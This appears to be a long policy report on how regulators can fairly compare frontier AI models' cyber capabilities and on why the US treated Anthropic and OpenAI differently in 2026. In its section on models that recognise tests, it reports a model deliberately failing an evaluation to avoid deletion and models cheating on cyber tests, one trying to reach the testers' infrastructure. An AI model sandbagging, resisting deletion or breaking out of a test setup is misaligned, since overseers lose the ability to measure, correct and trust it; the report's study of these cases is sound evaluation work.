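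A regulator can choose between the two standards by using the Code's requirement that testers at least match the elicitation abilities of the people who might misuse the model in the scenario under study. Testers need only a modest budget and ordinary tools to match novices, but a much larger budget to match a well-funded criminal group. Even then, giving each model the same number of tokens only approximates an equal budget, because developers charge different prices and split text into tokens differently. An attacker with $1,000 can buy more attempts on a cheaper model.

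Budgets matter less on tasks where extra spending barely changes the score. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures AI models' abilities, argues that a raw score is fine for such tasks, but that a measure has to account for spending where it raises scores a lot. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, AISI found that every model's score levelled off within its usual budget. Extra spending helps more on cyber tasks, probably because a model can run an exploit, see that it failed and try again.

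Evaluating models with large token budgets is expensive. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* describes a full evaluation as five runs on each of 107 tasks, at 50 million tokens a run, or up to 26.75 billion tokens for each model. The paper found that a statistical model fitted to 20 runs, cut off at one million tokens, could distinguish successive generations of models. But distinguishing a model from its successor is easier than distinguishing it from a competitor's model of the same generation. The paper also found it hard to predict which tasks a new model will solve that earlier models could not.

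Cost may be one reason why published comparisons are uneven. In AISI's April results for The Last Ones, Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each had 10 runs of up to 100 million tokens. Several slightly older models had only five runs of that length, and two much older ones stopped at 10 million tokens. Readers could compare all the models up to 10 million tokens, but comparisons beyond that were less certain. AISI is now trying to define "minimum informative budgets", the amount of computing after which adding more stops extending the range of tasks a model can do. A regulator could require every model to be tested up to that amount, even if some models need more tokens than others to get there.

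### Models that recognise a test

A test predicts real behaviour only if the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), reports AISI's results for Anthropic's Opus 4.6. The model identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but said so in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. Testers who relied on the model's remarks would therefore miss most cases in which it recognised a test.

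A model that recognises it is being tested can distort a comparison in two ways. It might sandbag, meaning deliberately perform below its ability, and so look less dangerous. It might also be more careful to refuse harmful requests than it is in ordinary use, which would make its safeguards look stronger. If one developer's model does either of these more than another's, testing both under identical conditions will not produce comparable scores.

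The evidence that models deliberately underperform, or sandbag, is mixed. According to CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), AISI's December 2025 trends report found that models could sandbag when prompted to, but found no evidence that they attempted it spontaneously. IAPS describes a model that worked out all the correct answers and then submitted a failing score to avoid deletion, although nobody had told it to preserve itself. This is evidence that sandbagging can arise without an instruction, but not that it is common in routine cyber tests.

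Models also cheat, which can push scores up. AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. In one case, testers had accidentally set an impossible task. The model kept trying, and eventually ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's testing infrastructure. AISI treats its detected cheating rates as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss some attempts.

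A regulator can reduce these problems by reading the transcripts of the runs as well as the scores. AISI does this partly because a pass rate alone cannot show whether a model failed through lack of skill, a software bug or poor tools. The Code also suggests fine-tuning, a short period of extra training, to draw out abilities that a model might otherwise hold back. The regulator has to apply the same checks to every model. If it looks for cheated successes in only one model's results and removes them from the score, it introduces a new difference in how the models are measured.

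### How to show that two models are equal

An ordinary significance test starts by assuming that two models are equal. It may find no significant difference simply because it includes too few runs, as may be the case with the ten-run comparisons of GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview. If a regulator treated that result as proof of equality, it could make almost any two models appear alike by running each only three times.

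Equivalence testing reverses the burden of proof. The regulator chooses a margin, δ, the smallest difference it considers important, and assumes that the models differ by at least that much unless the data show otherwise. To call the models equivalent, it must reject both the possibility that the first model is better by δ or more and the possibility that the second is. In practice, it calculates a 90% confidence interval for the difference and checks that the whole interval lies between −δ and +δ.

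The number of independent trials needed for each model is approximately

*n* = 2*p*(1 − *p*)(*z*₁₋α + *z*₁₋β/₂)² / δ²

where:

- *p* is the success rate the regulator expects from both models;
- α is the accepted risk of calling the models equivalent when they really differ by δ;
- β is the accepted risk of failing to confirm equivalence when the models really are equal, so that 1 − β is the test's power;
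- *z* with a subscript is the point on the standard normal curve that has that share of the curve below it.

Suppose the regulator expects both models to succeed 70% of the time and cares about differences of 10 percentage points. With α = 0.05 and 80% power, the two *z* values are 1.645 and 1.282, and the square of their sum is about 8.56. Then 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 × 8.56 ÷ 0.01 gives about 360 trials per model. Halving the margin to 5 points quadruples that number to about 1,440. The formula assumes the models are exactly equal. If they really differ by 3 points, still well inside the 10-point margin, the regulator needs about 530 trials per model.

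The spring results for GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview on AISI's expert tasks do not establish that the models are equivalent within the 10-point margin. If AISI made 105 attempts with each model, the 90% interval for the difference runs from about 7 points in Mythos Preview's favour to 13 points in GPT-5.5's, and the upper end is outside that margin.

They fall further short when some of the runs repeat the same task. Repeated runs on one task provide less evidence than the same number of runs on separate tasks, because they share whatever makes that task easy or hard for the model. If a model happens to know the software in one exercise, it may succeed five times out of five, but the last four successes add little evidence about its skill on other tasks. Statisticians estimate the effective number of trials by dividing the total by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of runs per task and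 ρ is the correlation between runs on the same task.

AISI's comparison of open-weight and closed models used 70 narrow tasks with five attempts at each, or 350 attempts per model, close to the 360 in the example. If the correlation between attempts at the same task were 0.5, those 350 attempts would be worth 350 ÷ 3, or about 117 independent trials. Even unlimited attempts at the same 70 tasks would be worth at most 140, so the regulator would need more tasks rather than more attempts.

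This conclusion is weaker in two cases. If testers give both models the same tasks, they can compare results task by task, which removes the variation caused by some tasks being harder for all models. And if the regulator cares only about those 70 tasks, perhaps because each represents a specific attack on a power grid, repeated runs count in full. They count for less when the regulator wants to draw conclusions about cyberattack in general.

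The margin is a policy choice that the regulator should make before testing. With a margin of 30 points, very different models would count as "equivalent", while a margin of half a point would require about 144,000 trials of each model in the example above. It is best to base the margin on the harm that a difference between models would cause. If a 10-point rise in the success rate would let attackers reach noticeably more targets, the margin should be smaller than 10 points.

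### Thresholds and borderline scores

Suppose a rule bans the sale of any model that succeeds on at least 50% of the tasks. One model scores 49% and stays on the market, while a competitor scores 51% and is withdrawn. If each score comes from 360 independent trials, each has a 95% margin of error of about 5 points, so the 2-point difference is far too small to show that the models differ.

Chance might even have reversed the outcome. If the models' true success rates are 49% and 51%, each has roughly a one-in-three chance of landing on the wrong side of the line. Both do about one time in eight, and the regulator then restricts the weaker model and clears the stronger one.

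One remedy is a borderline band. Below 45% the regulator clears the model, above 55% it restricts it, and in between it orders further testing. The table gives approximate chances for models with different true success rates, again with 360 independent trials:

| True success rate | Restricted under a single 50% threshold | Restricted at once under the band | Sent for further testing | Cleared at once |
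|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Under 1% | Under 1% | 3% | 97% |
| 49% | 35% | 1% | 92% | 6% |
| 51% | 65% | 6% | 92% | 1% |
| 60% | Over 99% | 97% | 3% | Under 1% |

With the band, the two nearly identical models usually get the same treatment, while clearly weaker or stronger models seldom need another test. Models scoring 44% and 46% still fall on different sides of one of its edges, but the model inside the band only faces another round of tests, which is a much smaller penalty than losing its market.

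In a close case, further testing should produce new kinds of evidence, because repeating the original test is inefficient. Measuring a success rate near 50% to within one percentage point would take about 9,600 independent trials. The regulator would probably learn more from harder tasks, larger budgets and attempts to break the safeguards. AISI has released a tool called optstop that keeps an evaluation running where uncertainty is high and stops it where the estimate is precise enough. Such tools save money, but the regulator has to fix the stopping rule in advance and apply it to both models, because stopping one model's runs as soon as its score falls below the threshold would bias the result.

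Extra tests for models in the band also take time, so the regulator needs a rule for whether those models can stay on sale during testing. If one company's borderline model stays on sale and another's does not, the regulator is still treating comparable models unequally.

The Code uses a related device, a safety margin. Developers have to allow for the possibility that a model will improve after the assessment, that testers drew out too little of its ability, or that attackers will get round its protections. The margin in effect lowers the threshold, perhaps from 50% to 45%, which makes the regulator less likely to miss a dangerous model. But models scoring 44% and 46% are then treated as differently as models scoring 49% and 51% were before.

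### The EU's "similarly safe or safer" models

The Code also has a formal rule for treating one model like another. A developer may claim that its new model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier one, called the safe reference model, and so avoid some of the work that a new model normally requires. Each claim covers one systemic risk, so a model could qualify for cyberattack but not for biological weapons.

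The reference model has to meet three conditions:

- It was on the market before the Code's safety chapter appeared in July 2025, or it has since gone through the full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the EU's AI Office has its report.
- The developer making the claim has enough visibility into the model's architecture, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards.
- There are no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

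The new model then has to meet three more conditions. The developer must not foresee any materially different way for the model to cause the harm. The model's scores on relevant lightweight benchmarks must all be no higher than the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error, although the developer may disregard minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. There must also be no known difference between the models, such as in their safeguards, that could foreseeably raise the risk materially. Where information is missing or measurements are uncertain, the developer has to leave a wide enough safety margin.

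This is a one-sided version of equivalence testing, since a new model may be much less capable than its reference and still qualify. With the numbers used earlier, it requires about 260 trials per model instead of 360.

A successful claim excuses the developer from several duties:

| Ordinary duty | When it falls away |
|---|---|
| Have independent outside experts evaluate the model | For each risk on which the model qualifies |
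| Give outside evaluators free access after release, including to the least protected version | For each risk on which the model qualifies |
| Send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months, for the developer's most capable models | If the model qualifies on every identified risk |
| Publish a summary of the model's safety report, where necessary | If the model qualifies |
| Publish a summary of the company's safety framework, where necessary | If all the company's models qualify |

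The developer still has to assess the model's risks before release, report serious incidents, and justify the comparison in its report to the AI Office. If the reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or do the work it skipped.

The visibility condition makes it very hard to use a competitor's closed model as the reference. Under the Code, a developer is assumed to have sufficient visibility into its own models. The same applies to any other model if the developer has everything it would need to do a full risk assessment, including the trained parameters. Companies with closed models do not give competitors those parameters, so Anthropic could not realistically have named GPT-5.5 as the reference for Fable 5, however similar their scores. An open-weight model from another company is a more realistic candidate, but published parameters alone may not be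 enough, and the model would also have to meet the other two conditions.

A developer can seldom rely on a competitor's clean record, but competitors' models count more readily elsewhere in the Code. A developer need not follow its commitment on protecting a model from theft if the model is less capable than at least one open-weight model, whoever made it, because thieves would gain little from stealing something worse than what they can download. A developer may also have to update its safety report because of a competitor's model. One of the Code's examples of a reason to update is a serious incident involving a "similar model", and a developer may judge similarity from public information.

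This caution is reasonable for a company assessing itself, because it has a motive to find a flattering comparison and no way to inspect the other product. But it also means the rule mostly promotes consistency within each company. Two developers with equally risky models may face different workloads if one has a suitable earlier model of its own and the other is new to the market. Small increases could also add up if each new model became the reference for the next. Five successive rises of 2 points would leave the last model 10 points above the first.

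The AI Office is better placed to compare companies. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), it can obtain access to models for evaluation and, in serious cases, ask a developer to restrict or withdraw one. It could test two competitors' models side by side, although it has said it prefers to hold technical discussions with developers first.

### Classified and public benchmarks

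*Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) argues that the classified cyber benchmark in the June executive order could serve as a basis for a workable mandatory system. A common government test could also make treatment more equal, because every developer would face the same tasks.

A regulator has several reasons to keep its test tasks and thresholds secret. Published tasks can end up in the training data of later models, which then score well by remembering the answers. A realistic task may contain a flaw in software that people still use, so publishing it would help attackers. The choice of tasks may also reveal which attacks the government fears and what its own agencies know how to do. And a developer that knows the exact threshold can adjust the version it submits to score just below it.

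However, if the whole process is classified, outsiders cannot check any of the seven steps. They cannot tell whether officials tested the released version of each model, gave both the same budget or removed the same safeguards. A developer that learns only that its model crossed the line cannot know whether a competitor's model was held to the same line. Ordinary mistakes also become harder to find. AISI disclosed its own set-up errors, including the impossible task that led a model to attack its systems. In a classified programme, a similar error could decide whether a product stays on sale, and only insiders could notice it.

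Most reasons for secrecy apply to the tasks and perhaps the threshold, and much less to the method. For the Kimi K3 assessment, UK AISI and CAISI used both public and private benchmarks, but still published the token limit and number of attempts for the simulated attack, and confidence intervals for the exploit tests. They also explained that Kimi K3's overall cyber score had a wider interval than the others because it came from a single benchmark of 41 tasks. Readers could therefore judge how much weight to give the result without seeing every task. But the averages for the leading American models hid any differences between companies.

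Classification in one country can also limit a regulator in another. The Code lets developers black out parts of their reports to the AI Office where national security laws require it. An American company's classified test results might therefore never reach European officials comparing its model with a competitor's.

Public tests that imitate classified ones could provide a partial check. The Code lists such "proxy evaluations for classified materials" among its acceptable methods. If a proxy had ranked earlier models in nearly the same order as the classified benchmark, outsiders could run it on two new models. If the government then restricted only the lower-scoring model, they would have good grounds to ask why, though the classified test might have detected a danger that the proxy missed.

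## Why were the developers treated differently?

No single explanation fits everything the government did to Anthropic and OpenAI. Mythos 5 was better than GPT-5.5 at exploiting flaws, which gave officials a reason to worry about it more. The lack of written rules helps explain why one company got a ban and the other a request. Hostility to Anthropic may have made the response harsher, but it was probably not the only cause, because officials restricted OpenAI's next model two weeks later.

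### Six explanations and their predictions

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| A real difference in risk | Officials act on the most dangerous models, whoever makes them, and relent when the danger falls |
| The accident of being first | The first developer to reach a worrying level gets the roughest treatment, and later ones benefit from what officials learned |
| Release before review | Officials can ask a developer to delay an unreleased model, but may need legal force to withdraw one already on sale |
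| Willingness to cooperate | A developer that agrees to a request avoids an order, and an order ends once the developer makes commitments |
| Hostility to Anthropic | Anthropic fares worse than a competitor with an equally risky model |
| Improvisation without rules | Officials' reasons and methods change from week to week, even for the same developer |

Several of these explanations could be true at once, but not all of them justify unequal treatment. A real difference in risk justifies it. Being first, or having already released the model, can excuse it for a few weeks while officials catch up, but hostility neither justifies nor excuses it.

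### Kessler's testimony

Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, defended the June order at a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing in July. Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat, asked him about a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House before the order. Kessler would neither confirm nor deny the report, but said of the order, "It wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global, 2026). He attributed the order to the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When Jayapal pressed him on whether his bureau had done that evaluation, he said the job belonged to CAISI, another part of the Commerce Department.

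This answer does not rule out that a call prompted the order. Amazon contacted officials on the evening of 11 June, and the letter reached Anthropic less than 24 hours later, so officials had little time to test the jailbreak. Kessler may have meant an earlier evaluation of the model's abilities, since the government had examined Fable 5 before its release on 9 June and had not stopped the launch. If Kessler meant that evaluation, officials already knew what the model could do, and Amazon's warning changed their minds about whether its safeguards would hold.

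Kessler also confirmed that the order had not gone through interagency review, and said none was required. The Commerce Department had used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that one company now needs an export licence for a named item or transaction. The State, Defense and Energy Departments review licence applications, but they do not have to approve these letters. The Defense Department, which was fighting Anthropic in court at the time, therefore had no formal role in the decision, though its officials may have had an informal one.

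Ami Bera, another Democrat, praised Anthropic's cooperation and asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler answered that his bureau had "tools at our disposal" for restricting models whose developers did not follow the path set out in the June executive order, and that companies now knew this. His answer supports the cooperation explanation. It is also hard to reconcile with the White House's position that the path is voluntary, because Kessler was describing a penalty for not taking it.

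### Amazon's part

Amazon invests in Anthropic, supplies it with cloud computing and develops competing models. Project Glasswing, the programme that received Mythos 5, also included Amazon's cloud business, according to Prospect's *Trump’s Anthropic spat has made the case for AI sovereignty* (2026).

Amazon's interests conflict. A ban on Fable 5 could reduce the value of Amazon's stake and deprive its cloud customers of a popular model, but it could also send some of them to Amazon's own models. The public record does not show which interest, if any, influenced the company. Its researchers may simply have reported a problem they found, and their warning could be accurate even though Amazon is a competitor.

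The finding may have been modest. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who had read Amazon's report, told the Wall Street Journal that Fable 5's information about vulnerabilities was far more valuable to defenders than to attackers, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law*.

Which models Amazon tested matters more for equal treatment. If its researchers tried their prompts only on Fable 5, officials learned of a defect in one company's product but not of the same defect in other companies' models. They could then have treated the developers differently without any ill will. That excuse became weaker on 12 June itself, when Anthropic said publicly that GPT-5.5 could do the same thing. Officials could have checked this claim with the prompts they already had.

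### Risk, timing and cooperation

Risk explains fairly well which models officials restricted. They did not restrict GPT-5.5, which trailed Mythos 5 in exploitation, but they did restrict GPT-5.6, which Axios' source called "Mythos-like". *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (Lee, 2026) concludes from the restriction on GPT-5.6 that the government was starting a policy for the whole industry rather than singling out Anthropic.

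But risk does not explain why officials banned one model and made a request about another of similar ability. It also does not easily explain a later case. In the summer, AI Frontiers reported a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.6 Sol, which seems worse than the narrow one Anthropic described in June. No public account mentions an export order against OpenAI in response. Officials may have acted privately, or OpenAI may have repaired the fault quickly. Defenders had also had more time to prepare by then. Still, if a jailbreak of a highly capable model justified a ban in June, officials need to explain why it did not in the summer.

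The timing of release explains some of the difference in method. A request before launch is milder than a recall after it, because customers don't lose anything they already had. Anthropic had already released its model, so it had more reason to refuse than OpenAI did, and officials had more reason to use legal force.

It is unclear when officials first asked Anthropic to hold back the model. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that an official told Axios the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. If that request came before 9 June, both developers received a similar request before launch, and the main difference is that Anthropic refused. If it came after Amazon's warning, Anthropic had about a day to decide whether to withdraw a product, based on evidence it says it received only verbally. David Sacks's account, in which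 Amodei refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model, fits the second possibility better.

Lutnick lifted the controls in return for commitments, which also fits the cooperation explanation. But Anthropic had already cooperated in other ways. It had given officials access to Fable 5 for testing before release, and it obeyed the order the same night. It had refused one request and disputed the evidence for it.

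Anthropic may also have suffered from being first. After June, officials made requests of OpenAI, and by August they had a framework. However, OpenAI's talks with officials about GPT-5.6 had started before Anthropic took its models offline, so what officials learned from the Fable 5 affair can explain only part of OpenAI's easier treatment.

### Improvisation

The government's reasons changed during June. The official who spoke to Axios said Fable 5 had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, which might take a few weeks. Under that reasoning, the date of its return depended on the government's progress. In his letter of 30 June, Lutnick instead tied it to Anthropic's conduct. Both reasons could be sincere, but a company trying to get its product back would need to know which one mattered.

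People close to the administration also disagreed. Sacks defended the action against Fable 5, but after the White House asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6, he warned that the country would abandon its pro-innovation strategy "at our peril", as Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* reported. In Congress, Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee that questioned Kessler, complained that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Kessler said he expected more rules on releases of frontier models, but told a Republican member that more regulation does not necessarily mean more national security.

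Improvisation can explain why officials used different methods in June, but not why they used the harsher one on Anthropic. With only two cases, Anthropic would have received the harsher method half the time by chance alone.

### The Pentagon dispute

The argument that hostility explains the unequal treatment rests largely on a quarrel that began months before Fable 5 existed. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the most detailed public account of that quarrel.

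US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, used them under terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. It nevertheless granted Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

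That autumn the department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and make Claude available to the military "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. It argued that Claude could not yet handle autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law was not written for the surveillance that AI makes possible. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services, so the demand applied, at least on paper, to every AI contractor.

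On 24 February Hegseth gave Amodei until the 27th to accept, or he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department and its partners. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude is a danger and the second that it is indispensable.

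Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and told every federal agency to stop using its technology. About an hour later, Hegseth directed his department to designate the company a supply chain risk and barred anyone doing business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. Anthropic received the formal designation on 4 March. That morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the memo justifying it, emailed Amodei about a new contract and said, "I think we are very close here."

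OpenAI announced its own deal to provide AI to the Pentagon around the time of the break. Hegseth had told Anthropic that other suppliers had never raised such concerns. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater". He wrote that the Pentagon disfavoured Anthropic because the company had not supported Trump, had supported AI regulation and had kept to its red lines.

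OpenAI's terms partly determine whether the Pentagon had a good reason to treat the two companies differently. If OpenAI accepted the clause that Anthropic had refused, the companies differed in the way that mattered to the department. But Anthropic's refusal explains much less of the difference in treatment if OpenAI obtained equivalent limits in another form. Amodei's memo suggests that OpenAI obtained weaker limits, but he was not a neutral source.

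### The two court rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, section 3252 of the military procurement code and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA), so the company went to two courts.

| | Section 3252 | FASCSA |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit |
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" | A person, with no mention of an adversary |
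| Ruling | 27 August: unlawful | 25 September: lawful, by two votes to one |
| Was it retaliation for speech? | Yes | No |
| Status | Permanent injunction against the designation | Designation in force; Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case |

Lin's ruling also covered Trump's instruction to the agencies and Hegseth's ban on commercial activity. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. By then the government had conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, so its only remaining claim was that it could not trust the company. Michael's memo gave Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason the risk had grown. Officials had written the memo after two of the three actions it was supposed to justify, and Lin found no evidence that they had considered anything milder.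 She also doubted that the department feared sabotage from a company it was still trying to sign a contract with.

The D.C. Circuit majority saw "no causal connection" between Anthropic's advocacy and its exclusion. The key passage, which Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces, relies on the order of events. Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding, yet the department gave it a large contract. In January Amodei published a long essay calling for limits on AI weapons, and the department kept negotiating. It acted only after Anthropic finally refused the clause. The majority acknowledged Hegseth's insults but noted that his post was mainly about the contract.

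This is the best argument that the government was not retaliating, and it is a good one. But the refusal of 26 February was both a decision about a contract and a public criticism of the government, so action the next day fits either motive. The breadth of the response is better evidence of motive. A department worried about an unreliable supplier would want Claude out of its own systems, but it would gain little security from stopping a military caterer from buying Claude for its accounting.

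The courts also disagreed about whether Anthropic could enforce its restrictions by technical means. Lin found that it could not, since it had no access to a model once the military had installed it and had to let the department test each new version first. The majority thought Anthropic could enforce them through training. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that the judges cited tasks Claude had refused for government users. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), Anthropic later resolved those problems, and the government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate a model already in use.

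The rulings conflict less than their outcomes suggest. They apply different laws, and the majority said it had "no quarrel" with the conclusions in the California case, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). One can consistently believe that the Pentagon excluded Claude from its own work because of the contract, and that Trump and Hegseth extended the punishment to the rest of the government and to private business because of the criticism. But the two courts disagree about the motive for the designation.

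Each side has outside support. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank sympathetic to the administration, argued that Lin underestimated the uncertainty created when a vital supplier keeps control over lawful military uses (Thayer (2026), *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*). CCIA, a technology trade group that had backed Anthropic in court, highlighted Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson's dissent (CCIA (2026), *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities*). Henderson warned that the majority's reading makes a contractor a security risk merely for being willing and able to enforce terms the department finds too restrictive.

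For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work, but the ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, again arguing retaliation (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Such requests usually fail, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected this one to succeed because the full court has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

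### Was the June order retaliation?

Neither court ruled on the export order, which came from a different department under a different law. The Pentagon dispute can show that some officials were hostile to Anthropic, but it can't show that hostility caused what the Commerce Department did three months later.

The argument that the order was retaliation begins with that history. In February Trump threatened to use "the Full Power of the Presidency" against Anthropic if it was unhelpful while agencies phased out its products. Offices in the Commerce Department removed those products in early March. By June Anthropic had won a preliminary injunction against the government in California, and the D.C. Circuit had heard its other case on 19 May. The Commerce Department then issued the order, which had no known precedent, without giving specific reasons. It cut off even the foreign partners Anthropic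 had vetted. Prospect's article presents the order as evidence that the administration still held a grudge.

The best evidence that the June order was not mainly meant to hurt Anthropic is the government's cooperation with the company that spring. Anthropic briefed several agencies on Mythos Preview, and in April Amodei met senior White House officials to discuss working together on it. News reports said that the NSA and NASA had begun to use the model. Lin thought this cooperation undermined the Pentagon's claim to fear Anthropic. But officials who mainly wanted to hurt the company had little reason to adopt its newest product. The order also did not cover Anthropic's other models, came after a warning from one of the company's own investors, and ended within three weeks.

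The request to OpenAI is strong evidence that officials were responding to capability, but weaker evidence that they treated the companies equally. By late June the government had faced nearly two weeks of complaints that it was singling out Anthropic, and restricting a competitor's model was one way to answer them. The request also does not show how officials would have reacted if Amazon had reported a jailbreak in an OpenAI model three days after launch. The government therefore probably did not target only Anthropic, but it remains plausible that it was quicker to coerce Anthropic.

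### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has demanded information from several developers. In October, CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reported that the commission had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations, in an inquiry that began in the summer. The FTC reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026), it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received such demands too.

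The commission is treating the companies more evenly than they were treated in June, because it is using the same kind of legal power on competitors at about the same time. But two subpoenas can differ enormously in scope, and the commission could still pursue one company harder than another. The inquiry is also poor evidence of why the Commerce Department acted as it did, because a different agency is running it and it concerns possible harm to consumers.

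### What the public evidence cannot separate

Anthropic was the first developer to release a model at this level and the only one known to have had such a model on sale when officials intervened. The June cases therefore cannot show whether officials treated it worse because it was first or because it had already released the model.

The effects of a developer's cooperation and the administration's hostility are also hard to separate. Officials may have issued the order because Amodei refused their request, and would have done the same to any chief executive who refused. Or they may have been quicker to see his refusal as defiance after months in which the administration had publicly accused his company of trying to strong-arm the military.

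In the California case, the administrative record revealed when officials had written their reasons. Similar documents from June would help to choose between the explanations:

| Document | Question it would help to answer |
|---|---|
| CAISI's assessments of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, with their dates | Did officials evaluate the risk before Amazon's warning, or only afterwards? |
| Officials' messages to Anthropic from May to 12 June | Did Anthropic refuse to delay the launch, or only to withdraw the model after it? |
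| Amazon's report, and any tests of the same prompts on GPT-5.5 | Did officials know whether a competitor's model had the same weakness? |
| White House messages to OpenAI about GPT-5.6 | Did officials threaten an export order if OpenAI refused? |
| Messages about the order between the White House and the Commerce and Defense Departments | Did the Pentagon dispute influence the decision? |
| Any official response to the jailbreak of GPT-5.6 Sol | Did officials apply the same standard to OpenAI later? |
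| OpenAI's full contract with the Pentagon | Did OpenAI accept the terms that Anthropic refused? |

The government may have good reasons to keep the technical assessments secret. It could still release their dates, which would do much to test Kessler's account.

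## What does the law require when a government treats similar cases differently?

US agencies normally have to explain why they treat similar cases differently, but Congress has exempted export controls from the statute that courts use to enforce this rule. To challenge the June order, Anthropic would have had to argue that the Commerce Department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. Most such claims do not depend on how officials treated OpenAI. EU law comes closer to a general right to equal treatment, although it lets legislators address a problem in stages.

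### Is-informed letters

Most export controls are published rules, and a company checks its product and destination against them to find out whether it needs a licence. An is-informed letter instead goes privately to one company. Its licence requirement takes effect immediately, and the Bureau of Industry and Security does not have to publish a proposal or invite comments first (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

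The bureau has often used these letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. The letters often precede a public rule, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The June letter was the first known to cover every foreign national in the world.

Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. The law firm analysis Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in it:

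- 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, a regulation under which the bureau can require a licence if an item might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.
- 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.

The regulation is poorly suited to a worldwide ban. It concerns particular countries, but the letter also cut off Canadians and did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models served. Mayer Brown accepted that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but that worry doesn't explain a licence requirement for users everywhere else.

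Section 4817 has no such list of countries, but its controls apply to technologies that the government has identified through an interagency process, which must include a period for public comment. As Kessler told Congress, the June order had not gone through interagency review. Unless officials had identified this kind of model earlier, the department used its section 4817 power without first identifying the technology through the required process.

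### Is answering a prompt an export?

The department can require an export licence only for an export, a re-export or a transfer within a foreign country. The letter covered sending the models abroad and releasing them to foreign nationals anywhere. The rules treat some releases inside the United States as exports. For example, a company that shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in California has made a "deemed export" to that person's home country.

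Whether a chatbot's user receives an export depends on what the user is said to receive. The model's weights, its trained parameters, are the easiest part to classify as technology, but they stay on Anthropic's servers and customers never see them. Rozenshtein notes that a control on weights alone would have affected mainly Anthropic's foreign employees, possibly including people needed to repair the flaw. It would not have forced the company to cut off the public.

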